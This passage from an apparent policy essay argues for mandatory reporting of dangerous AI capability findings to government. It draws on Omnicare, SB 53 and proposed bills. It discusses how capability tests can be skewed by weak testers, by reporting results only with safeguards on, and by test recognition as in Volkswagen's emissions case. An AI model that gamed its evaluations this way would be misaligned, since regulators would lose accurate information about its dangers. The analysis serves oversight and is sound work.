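*Omnicare* is a securities case, and its reasoning carries over only in part. The statute in that case makes companies liable without intent to deceive, while § 1001 requires a knowing and willful falsehood. Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed with only part of the opinion, thought that people who rely on an expert expect only an inquiry that the expert considers adequate. He would have required intent to deceive where the two sides honestly differed over what was adequate. His view is closer to what a prosecutor would have to prove under § 1001, while the majority's is closer to SB 53, whose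 exception requires a statement to be reasonable. The majority also drew on general principles of misrepresentation, which apply most strongly when the speaker has special knowledge that the listener lacks, as a developer does when it briefs CAISI.

### Where the industrial comparison fails

Unlike a defect such as a slipping ignition switch, a dangerous AI capability can also be useful. A model that can plan difficult laboratory work may be valuable to vaccine researchers for the same reason that it is dangerous. Harm also depends on what users do with the model. The developer can respond with safeguards or restricted access without withdrawing the product, but if it has published the model's weights, it has no equivalent of a recall.

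There is no agreed standard for how much AI capability is too much, whereas GM's engineers could compare their switch with a torque specification and regulators could compare Volkswagen's emissions with a legal limit. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues for mandatory reporting of capabilities, acknowledges that it is hard to translate benchmark results into a level of risk. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a regulatory framework proposed by OpenAI described the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods and thresholds the system would depend on. A duty to report "unacceptable" risk would therefore be nearly impossible to enforce. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a government-led project, suggests setting very conservative reporting thresholds while the science develops. The same approach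 would suit private developers, since filing a report is much less of a burden than delaying a release.

Results also depend on how hard the testers try. The official emissions test was so predictable that Volkswagen could program its cars to recognize it. In AI tests, the developer can choose the setup, and an unskilled or half-hearted team will tend to get a reassuring answer. McCaslin and colleagues describe model reports that gave results only with safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once users found a way around them. The adequate letter therefore describes both setups. Officials should treat 0 of 10 as evidence of the second team's skill and effort as well as of the model's capability.

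### Objections to telling the government

Developers have real trade secrets, but a count of a model's successes is rarely one of them. The sensitive part is usually the method used to elicit the performance, or the fact that the model exists. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, recommend short public summaries, with details going to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. SB 53 already works partly this way. A developer that redacts trade secrets must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025). Confidentiality works only if developers trust it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system, as a warning that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting.

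Leaks of hazardous detail are a more serious worry, because someone could learn the task from a stolen report. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers omit such details from public reports and give them to an independent third party, which would then add a statement to the report. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a legally protected coordinator who would sort reports and pass each to the right agency, as already happens with software vulnerabilities. In the invented case, the company can tell officials that three trials succeeded and let inspectors read the transcripts on site, without giving officials copies. Some risk would remain, but keeping officials uninformed would deny them time to prepare defenses.

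A company may fear that reporting a dangerous capability will incriminate it. American companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, though their employees do, and finding a dangerous capability is not an offense. The main legal risk is that victims of a later attack could cite the report to show that the company knew of the danger. European aviation rules require reporting, protect those who report, and remove identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends a similar approach for AI, and *Beyond Training* (2026) supports separating reporting from liability and creating independent investigators. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or "good faith" credit for companies that disclose near-misses.

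Immunity should be narrow, so that a company cannot escape responsibility for releasing a model it knows to be dangerous by reporting the danger first. A reasonable rule would bar penalties based on the finding itself but allow them for false or late reports and for a careless release. A developer that reports under this rule gives up less than it may think, since victims' lawyers could probably obtain the memo in a lawsuit anyway.

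Regulators could also receive more reports than they can read. A working group convened by Governor Newsom warned that adverse events are hard to define and that governments may lack the staff to monitor reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could file false reports to distract officials. That danger is smaller when only a few known developers have to report.

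A narrow trigger for reporting would help more, such as a model's first success at a listed task that earlier models had failed. A short first report would help too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that some facts are hard to assess at the outset and may be better left to a follow-up.

The hardest objection to answer is that staff will stop writing frank memos if they expect officials to read them. A GM manager kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin because NHTSA might notice it, and an AI analyst who expects officials to read "5 percent" may write "low" instead. In *Omnicare* the Supreme Court saw no reason to think that liability for misleading opinions would discourage useful opinions, because companies selling shares have strong reasons to talk to investors, but an analyst writing an internal memo has no such incentive.

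In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk encourages companies to say nothing about it. Another replied that the ban does more good than harm if companies must also disclose risks in reasonable detail. The same reasoning applies to memos. If the law requires companies to report every result on a fixed list of tests, along with their formal judgment and any dissent, they must do so even if nobody writes a memo. Staff might still soften their percentage estimates, so officials should rely more on the test results.

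### Competing proposals

Proposals for disclosure to governments disagree about what should trigger a report. Anthropic's proposed minimum rules would have developers publish a summary of their tests when they release a model. Two other proposals focus on models that companies use internally. Charnock and colleagues list what a developer should disclose about such a model's abilities, uses, safeguards and oversight. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, offers a single report format meant to meet the requirements of California, New York and the European code. *The Closing Window* would require reports on the capabilities themselves.

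A draft bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities and would require the department to alert Congress to the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*. The draft did not specify penalties.

| Proposal | Trigger | Recipient | Would officials hear of the invented finding before release? |
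|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release, or a substantial new capability in a released model | The public | No |
| Charnock and colleagues | Use of a model for important internal work; new test scores at least every 90 days | The public in summary; regulators and trusted outsiders in detail | Probably, if the company uses the model this way and the result is a clear jump |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | Internal use of a substantially more capable or riskier model | Regulators, with some indicators kept from the public | Only if it bears on internal use |
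| *The Closing Window* | Capabilities, before they become catastrophic | Government | Yes |
| Moran's draft bill | Dangerous capability | Commerce Department | Yes, if 3 of 10 counts as dangerous |

The proposals that depend on internal use address a real gap, but they fit this case poorly because the main danger comes from public use. A capability trigger fits better if it lists specific tests. If it said only "dangerous", the developer could argue that the second team's result had settled the matter.

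Experts also disagree about which companies the law should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that it should cover large developers as companies, not particular models. Newsom's working group cautioned that thresholds based on a developer's size might miss important companies, and thought computing power might be the most attractive test. SB 53 uses both size and computing power. This combination covers the invented developer but exempts a small company with an equally capable model from most duties.

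*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) raises a problem that none of these triggers solves. Regulators in California and New York receive summaries of internal risk assessments without the test data, and neither state has an independent way to check them. Even the proposed federal evaluation law, which would let officials demand a model's code and weights, assumes that they know which company to investigate. If the invented developer never mentioned the first team's result, CAISI would have no reason to ask for it. A reporting duty would make that omission illegal, but officials would still need an inspector, an auditor or the memo's author to tell them about the result.
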